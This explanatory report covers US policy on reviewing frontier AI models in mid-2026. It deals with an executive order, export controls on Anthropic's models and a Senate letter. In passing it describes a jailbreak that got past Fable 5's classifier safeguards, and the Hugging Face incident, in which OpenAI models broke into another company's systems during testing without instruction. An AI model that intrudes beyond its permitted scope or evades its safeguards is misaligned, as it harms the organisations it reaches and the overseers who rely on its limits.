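# Congressional Democrats' response to the August 2026 voluntary AI review system

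## What was the voluntary review system that Democrats were responding to?

On 3 August 2026 the Trump administration announced that it had finished a voluntary system under which AI companies could let the government examine their strongest models before release. It kept the document secret. Democrats in Congress objected. Five senators wrote to six senior officials that day (the August letter), calling the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asking for a framework in law. Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said President Trump was "too busy cashing in" to protect the public. Earlier that summer, on 12 June, the Commerce Department had suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models (the June directive). In July, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing,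 without anyone telling them to (the Hugging Face incident).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same system can draft a contract, write software and, more relevant here, find security holes in other people's software. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, counts only models that equal or beat today's best, so a model stops qualifying once better ones are released.

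Most American frontier models are closed. Customers send requests to the company's servers and never receive a copy of the model, so the company can restrict it or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone can download, run and adapt the model. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, that many firms would rather tune such a model to their own needs than pay a premium for a closed one. Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models heavily. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so a check before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

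### The order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of the order concerns defending government computers and a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, for finding and patching software flaws. In section 3, Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days, until 1 August, to build the review system. They were to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department's standards institute.

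The departments had to produce a classified set of tests that measure a model's skill at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model", the class the review applies to. The departments also had to work with developers to design the voluntary framework, which sets out how a review works. The administration later withheld that document.

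As designed, a review begins when a developer asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the developer may give federal agencies access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, who get the model early and can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a comparable model.

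Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the model is released to those trusted partners, so the government could see it well over a month before ordinary customers do. Most press accounts said the 30 days ended at the public launch. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but hacked poorly would fall outside the order's definition.

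Section 3 of the order says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can decline to take part without penalty, and the order sets no standard that a model must meet before release. The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

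But the disclaimer covers only section 3. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the June directive, which rested on export controls (legal limits on supplying listed goods or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals), came ten days after the signing. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at the same Georgetown centre as Bresnick. Ji calls the result a "soft compliance system", voluntary in name, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, went further, telling Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime". Ji's description fits the text better, because the order doesn't require companies to get a licence. Still,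 a company that had just watched Anthropic pull two models off the market had good reason to cooperate.

### The announcement and the closed meeting

The deadline fell on a Saturday. On Monday 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was "complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps had begun, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The same article quotes the official as saying that the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three that had commented on a draft. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official also confirmed that the framework was finished and that a meeting with companies would follow on Tuesday, but gave no details of the framework's contents.

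The White House said little else about the document over the two days, and neither outlet named the official. Trump's order classifies the tests but not the framework, which people outside the companies had expected to read. The official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted Tuesday's staff-level meeting, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) and Gao, who counts more than ten companies. Sources told Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended with some smaller firms. Outsiders learned about the framework's contents only from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

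The fullest of these accounts is Axios' *Scoop* (2026). According to its sources, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but it does not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The model would spend the 30 days in a high-security environment, where fewer employees would have access to it and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would share the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form rather than early versions. Testers would then see roughly what customers will get, but the developer would have less time to fix any problems they find.

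The exclusion of open-weight models is the best-attested part of the system. Three people familiar with the policy described it to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios' sources added that the framework expressly states that it does not restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, heard that officials had told companies they were keeping the exemption for now but considering ending it. These accounts agree that open models are exempt, but they may come from the same few sources because so few people were in the room.

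If they are right, the framework's drafters chose to exclude open models. Executive Order 14409 does not distinguish between open and closed models; its only criterion is skill at cyber operations. Under that exclusion, a model that crossed the NSA's threshold could skip review because its developer planned to publish the weights. This was still somewhat hypothetical in August 2026, since open models did not yet match the top American ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note.

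The reports conflict on whether the framework was final and whether companies had seen it. The White House official called it complete, while Forlini describes companies reviewing a "current draft" and could not establish whether the text was final. Hours before the meeting, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the details, although three of them had already commented on a draft. Most likely, the companies had read a July version but not the finished one. Two of Mitchell's sources said that some in the industry left the meeting feeling they had little guidance on how the system would work.

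People outside the invited companies knew even less about the system. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported on 4 August that the White House had not disclosed the document, the test measures or the date on which companies would begin using the system. Outsiders also did not know who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments. Three sources told Axios, in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), that the administration had no plan to publish the document, and it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. AI companies that had not been invited therefore had to decide whether to volunteer for a process they could not read about. According to Semafor, officials nevertheless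 told the firms present that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework.

### Why voluntary, and why secret

Trump's stated reason for keeping the system voluntary was to avoid burdening innovators, the same reason he had long given for deregulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from the day of the signing, warns against such burdens and contrasts the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's partnership with industry.

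Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, made a more practical case on the record at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on the day of the meeting. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth, development, and innovation" and reports his claim that it would be out of date within 48 hours of adoption. He wanted a flexible structure in which government and industry share information and adapt after each breach. Models do change faster than rules, so obsolescence is a real concern for a statute that wrote particular test scores into law. It is much less of a concern for one that specified only who must submit a model and to whom, and left the tests to an agency.

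Cairncross also called open source "vital" to spreading the American vision of AI abroad and said the administration wanted the world to prefer American open models. He did not give this as the reason for the exemption, but the two are consistent.

The case for secrecy was weaker. Its defenders cited national security and the fact that the document would keep changing, according to Mitchell. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked for its reasons. Secrecy is easier to defend for the tests than for the framework, because publishing a hacking exam would help developers train their models to pass it and might give attackers ideas. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but he told Mitchell, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." His objection is hard to answer,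 because the White House official had treated the framework as unclassified. The government could also handle frequent changes to the document by posting each version.

Even a voluntary review was a departure for this administration. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI, which had required companies to run safety tests and share the results with the government. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing burdensome rules, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company held it back from the public. By early May the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as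 a "sharp change" from putting speed first.

Sources differ on how sharply policy changed. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare's article for the Arms Control Association, describes a move from a relatively free hand for companies to a "custodial stance". The Congressional Research Service stresses continuity, since the government still relied on voluntary tests and partnerships, though its attention had shifted from AI safety, such as whether a model acts on human values, to security against cyberattack. Both descriptions are accurate, because the administration now wanted to see the strongest models before their release but still declined to require that by rule.

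### What the minority could do about it

Democrats could do little to change any of this alone, because Republicans held the majority in both the House and the Senate in August 2026. Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony, but Republicans chaired the committees and could outvote Democrats on them, so Democrats needed Republican consent to subpoena the framework. Republican leaders also decided which bills came to a vote. House members can force a bill to the floor if 218 of them sign a petition, but Democrats needed Republican signatures to reach that number.

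Democrats could complain publicly or write to officials, who faced no legal penalty for ignoring letters from the minority. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Mitchell it was "disappointing" that the White House had blocked the framework's release. Democrats could also introduce bills. In the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to end debate, they had enough seats to block a Republican AI law but too few to pass their own. Any bill to establish testing of AI models therefore needed votes from both parties, and Republicans who wanted a federal AI law of their own had some reason to bargain. The FRONTIER Act, a bill of this kind already before the House, had support from both parties, Gao reported that week.

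## What had happened in June and July 2026 to prompt the complaint?

Two sets of events prompted the August letter. In June the government forced two American models off the market within hours and slowed the launch of a third. It published almost nothing to explain why. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and the government took no visible action against either company.

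### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that use it for cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking.

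A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past such safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours. The company doubts that any developer can prevent jailbreaks completely.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon told Anthropic, and then Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

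An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

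Anthropic objected publicly that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that Lutnick had given no specifics and that officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which turned up a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new model launches. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with what the researchers had found.

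Administration officials, speaking anonymously, complained as much about Anthropic's attitude as about the flaw. One blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials also claimed the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The retreat probably doesn't matter much, because Amodei spoke to officials before the order went out. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asked for more time and information and did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

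### How an export rule reached people inside the United States

Under the deemed export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is legally exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to *Deemed exports*, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Sharing controlled source code with a German engineer in San Francisco would therefore count as an export to Germany if the engineer had a work visa, but not if the engineer had a green card.

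Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence. He did not have to publish a rule first. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Lawyers doubted that the rule covered a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rule applies to a "release" of technology, and a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The Bureau had long held that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Its three advisory opinions saying so were still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and Congress was considering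 a bill to give it the power that Lutnick had just assumed. Lutnick also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied the order to every foreign nationality.

The Commerce Department's best available answer is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Access can leak technology this way, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. But, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software with enough work, and the Bureau's rules do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

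### Eighteen days

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Herrera and Nolan write that officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build. Anthropic's eventual fix was a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

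Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, allowing a list of named organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but keeping the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could name everyone who would have it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

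Anthropic's later tests suggest that the original danger was small. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including one of its smallest, could reproduce the single working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the new safeguards and the old ones that had supposedly failed, and found them extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account, and the government published no findings to compare it with. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had already asked in a letter on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

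### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked, but did not order, OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The article's source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

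OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. But it objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders who needed them. CAISI ran more tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, and the general release followed on 9 July.

The administration gave conflicting descriptions of its role in model releases. Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later, when Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official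 was legally correct, since OpenAI was under no order. Kessler was franker about the pressure on companies, telling the House committee that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route.

### The case for acting fast and in private

Officials had reasons for alarm in June beyond Amazon's report. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said on 11 June that the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. No agency has publicly confirmed this, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Warner later signed the August letter, so at least one signatory shared the administration's fear of what these models could do.

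Trust between the government and Anthropic had also weakened. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, won approval, and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched.

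Officials may have sincerely believed that a bypass let anyone with a Fable 5 account use Mythos's hacking abilities. A public rule would have taken months to write, and describing the bypass would have shown attackers how to use it. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily before ordering anything, and the controls were temporary. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but accepts that the public record gave a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

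I<br>

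## What did the five senators' letter argue and ask?

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) posted the August letter in full. Most of it concerns what the government did in June, and a short passage covers the Hugging Face incident. It does not mention the finished framework that the White House announced the same day. The senators wrote only that "many questions of implementation remain", so they had probably finalized the text before the announcement.

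### Who signed it and who received it

Kirsten Gillibrand of New York led the letter, and Schiff (California), Mark Warner (Virginia), Chris Coons (Delaware) and Mark Kelly (Arizona) also signed it. Most of them sit on national security committees. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 17* (2025), which lists the Democrats' committee seats for this Congress, places Gillibrand, Warner and Kelly on Intelligence, and Gillibrand and Kelly also on Armed Services. Coons is on Foreign Relations. He and Schiff are on Judiciary, and he and Gillibrand are on Appropriations, which controls what agencies can spend.

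None of the five senators sits on the Commerce Committee, and only Warner sits on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Federal law requires the president to notify the Banking Committee before amending the export rules. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic didn't amend any rules, so no notice was required. That may help explain why the senators insisted that officials who use authority "delegated from Congress" must keep Congress fully informed.

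The senators wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Treasury Secretary Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, White House chief of staff Susan Wiles, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, and National Cyber Director Cairncross. They were mainly questioning people who had already restricted models. Bessent and Lutnick had dealt with Anthropic in June, and the offices of Kratsios and Cairncross had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The senators did not write to the NSA or the War and Homeland Security departments, which had helped build the review system.

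### From real risks to a law

The senators began by warning that frontier models, which can strengthen cyber defence, science and the military, can also make hacking and foreign spying easier. They called the Hugging Face incident a "dramatic example" and concluded that "the Federal Government cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". Near the end they also mentioned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The tests under Executive Order 14409 measure how well a model can hack, not whether it will do so unasked.

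The senators then discuss the June suspension of Anthropic's models, which they do not call wrong. They write that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns", but object that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" if the standards and the decision-making are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable".

The senators' three complaints, that decisions are ad hoc, opaque and unpredictable, overlap but differ. A decision is ad hoc if officials make it case by case, and opaque if outsiders can't see the reasons. The senators explain "unpredictable" at more length, saying that developers, customers and allies cannot tell whether access to an American model may be "restricted, suspended, or limited to government-approved users" at any time and without notice, under unpublished requirements.

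Being unpredictable in this sense has little to do with being strict. A law that banned every model above a published test score would be harsh but predictable, whereas nobody can plan for the exceptions made by a lenient government that lets nearly everything through after a few phone calls. Predictability can also differ between groups. Executive Order 14409 allows officials to share classified test results with developers, so a developer might foresee a restriction that its customers could not.

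The senators argued that people who can't predict access "will plan around that uncertainty". They said developers may delay releases or move money out of frontier work, customers may keep American models out of important systems, and allies may doubt that the models will be available when needed. The senators presented these as possibilities and named no company or government that had changed its plans. They could have cited some evidence. Legion LegalTech had sued over its lost access, and Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

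The senators also describe a less direct route to the same result. American developers guessing at what officials will tolerate may overcorrect and make their models refuse legitimate work. The classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back did block more harmless coding requests. The senators' own example, that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models' refusals got in the way, is weaker because they give no evidence that government pressure caused those refusals. By either route, they wrote, the uncertainty creates "an opening" for China.

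The senators propose a "statutory framework". They don't explain why it has to be a statute, but one reason is that a president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. Another is that companies cannot enforce this order in court, since section 5 disclaims any enforceable right.

Still, this is the weakest step in the argument, because the June directive also rested on a statute. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Commerce Department wide discretion and few procedural duties. The senators asked for a framework that is "public, durable, and technically grounded". Putting the rules into law would make them durable, but Congress would also have to require that they be public and technically grounded.

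### What came from the press release

Some of the harshest words that news reports associated with the letter are not in it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, speaking for herself, said that "current administration policy is a disaster" and called for a "regulatory" framework in her office's press release of 4 August, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The five senators together did not use the word "regulatory" for what they wanted. Warner's office published its own version of the release, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), without Gillibrand's statement.

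Gioino, writing in Fortune, presents Gillibrand's remark as part of the letter. She also attributes to the senators a sentence from the press office's summary, which predicts that without consistent policy customers would be "incentivized to migrate" to foreign models. In the letter, the senators wrote that companies and governments "may hedge by adopting" Chinese or other foreign models. A company that hedges might keep a Chinese model as a backup while still paying for an American one, whereas a company that migrates stops using the American one. The senators were less careful in their opening paragraph, where they state as fact that the administration's approach is "heightening market incentives" to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

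### The nine questions

The senators wanted to know what policy was in effect until Congress passed a law. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The senators first asked about the standards for restricting a model. Executive Order 14409 does not settle whether a model should be held back if the NSA finds that it is very good at hacking. But the senators worded the question loosely. They asked about restrictions "under the framework laid out under" the order, which authorises no restrictions, so an official could truthfully reply that no such standards exist.

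The senators next asked about legal authority, including whether the government would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States. They called the power that Lutnick used "infrequently used", which needs qualifying if they meant the "is informed" letter itself. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter was unusual for its reach.

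According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the law requires the process for identifying sensitive emerging technologies to include a period for public comment, but it also allows the Commerce Secretary to impose interim controls. Lutnick cited the clause on interim controls. The senators' question matters because officials could use the same clause for each later model without ever writing a public rule.

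The senators list seven bodies in their question about responsible agencies and ask what each one does. The agencies' roles were hard to make out in June, when Commerce, the Treasury and two White House offices were all involved. A House member asked Kessler in July whether his export control bureau had done its own analysis, and he replied that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, S&P Global reported. He also insisted that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call", but would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order leaves the agencies' roles in technical work such as benchmarking unclear.

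The senators also asked whether independent experts could help design the tests. The order lets officials share assessments with researchers but gives outsiders no part in making them, and its "trusted partners" do not judge whether a model is safe. Developers already involve outsiders more than this. Anthropic said that the British government's AI institute and several private organisations helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, as part of testing that took thousands of hours overall. Without independent experts in the government's process, nobody outside it can tell whether a finding against a model is sound.

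The longest list of demands concerns the rights of a company under restriction: notice, a chance to present technical evidence, protection of trade secrets, deadlines, rules for emergencies, a way to fix the problem, and an appeal. Export law does provide a limited form of appeal, and the rules don't seem to exclude a letter like Lutnick's. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau, in this case Kessler, who defended the directive before Congress and whose boss had signed it. He must decide within a "reasonable time", and his decision is final. The restriction normally stays in force during the appeal, so appealing is of little use to a company that is losing customers daily.

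Companies have limited legal recourse against export controls because Congress exempted these controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people comment on federal rules and challenge agency decisions in court. A company is left mostly with claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In such a case, the government can also show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the company may have to answer evidence it never sees.

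On lifting restrictions, the senators asked how officials would tell isolated jailbreaks from fixable vulnerabilities, and both from capabilities that create "unacceptable risk". They also wanted developers whose models have comparable abilities to be treated the same. Lutnick's stated grounds for lifting the controls on 30 June show why they asked. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. These promises cover Anthropic's conduct but don't set a level of safety that a model must reach, so another developer could learn little from them about how safe its own model must be. Lutnick also kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

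The senators' most pointed question was about informal pressure. They asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to modify a model, "formally or informally", especially if they hint at export controls should it refuse. They also asked how officials record such demands. Lutnick's letter of 26 June illustrates how little outsiders can learn about these dealings. Axios quotes it as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating, which left unclear what the company had promised about its future releases and whether it had felt free to refuse.

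The senators cited three laws in this question. One of them, the Administrative Procedure Act, is a poor fit because export controls are largely exempt from it. The exempted sections do not include the Freedom of Information Act, so the senators had a stronger basis for asking for records that the public could later request.

The senators also asked what officials would do to keep models available to American customers, allies, critical infrastructure operators and foreign employees who pose no risk. The June directive had at first exempted none of them. Finally, they asked whether the administration had assessed the risk that its actions would push customers toward Chinese models, but officials had not published an assessment.

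Four House members, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick a more specific set of twelve questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo. They asked for the technical evaluations behind the directive, and asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard and whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem. Those questions are harder to evade because they concern one decision, while the senators asked broader questions about policy that officials can answer in generalities.

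### The June directive under the senators' process

The senators did not write out a procedure, but their questions cover most of its parts. Amazon's finding reached the White House on Thursday 11 June. Under such a procedure, officials would first have had to decide whether it showed an isolated jailbreak, a flaw that Anthropic could fix, or a capability too dangerous to leave on the market. A designated agency would have reproduced the bypass and then tried the same tasks on rival models. On 12 June, Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match what Amazon's report showed. If the testers had agreed, officials would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well or find a better reason for restricting Fable 5.

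Anthropic would meanwhile get a written notice with the evidence, the legal basis and a deadline to reply. The company said officials had actually given it only verbal evidence by the night of the directive.

All this might take days, and officials who feared an attack over the weekend could not wait that long. The senators allow for that, since they want the government to be able to "act quickly when genuine risks arise". But an emergency order would need its own published standard and presumably a review date. Officials would also have to work out beforehand whom the order would cut off. If officials had asked Anthropic in June whether it could check nationality, they might have exempted the company's own staff and the vetted users of Mythos 5 from the start.

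To get the controls lifted, Anthropic would have to pass a stated test, such as blocking the technique in a given share of attempts, and the agency would record why it was satisfied. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could do part of this under existing law. Once the department has identified the technical features that worry it, it could publish a control in a holding category of the export list, so that every developer could see the threshold.

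Under the senators' process, a cautious official could still have suspended Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June. But the order would probably have been narrower, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

### Can the government be both too passive and too aggressive?

CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* summarises the letter as accusing the administration of swinging between passivity and overstepping. An official could fairly reply that the senators' complaints are inconsistent. They objected to the lack of notice when officials acted within a day of a major company's warning to the White House in June about a model already in public hands, then complained of passivity when officials held back in July. It is also not obvious what the government should have done in July. Hugging Face had detected the break-in days before OpenAI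 realised that its own model was responsible, so there was little left to stop. The order of 2 June directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but that is hard to apply to a break-in that nobody ordered.

The senators' best answer is that the lack of a standard explains what happened in both June and July. In June, customers around the world lost two products over a bypass that had turned up a few minor flaws. In July, a real intrusion into another company's systems led to no visible action. It is hard to think of a rule based on risk that would produce both results. Anthropic, which had the most reason to resent government power, took much the same position on 12 June. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that the directive did not follow such a process. *The Trump Administration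 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, likewise accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It recommends that Congress let presidents restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts.

The senators' position is consistent, because someone can want more action in one case and less in another if the cases differ in risk. But they never say how much risk should justify action, so they can't show that officials made the wrong decision in either month.

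The senators neither propose nor endorse a bill, although the FRONTIER Act was already before the House. They ask which agencies test models but don't say which one should. They don't call for compulsory reviews or mention a penalty for developers that refuse one. A voluntary programme written into law, with published rules and a right of appeal, would meet nearly every demand in the letter.

These omissions weaken the charge of passivity most. None of the nine questions is about the Hugging Face incident or about models that companies use only internally. The first and third questions come closest, by mentioning restrictions on "development". Two days later, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised the subject in a letter to Bessent, which his office published in *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026). He pointed out that the model in the OpenAI case was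 unreleased and asked how any oversight system would deal with "undisclosed models".

The voluntary framework would not reliably catch such a model, because a review starts only when a developer volunteers a model it plans to release. Catching it would require some authority over what companies do inside their laboratories before they offer a model to customers. That is a larger power than the one Lutnick used in June, and the senators did not say whether they would grant it.

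## Do unclear American rules push companies toward Chinese AI?

The five senators argued that the risk of suddenly losing access makes American models less valuable and gives buyers a reason to arrange a substitute. An open-weight model suits that purpose because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the senators expected China to gain.

Companies put off by unclear American rules don't always turn to Chinese AI. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) cites Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who said that companies and governments would explore non-American models until Washington made its criteria clearer. He named Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada as well as Chinese developers. One American company's trouble can also benefit another, as when Japan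 suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence.

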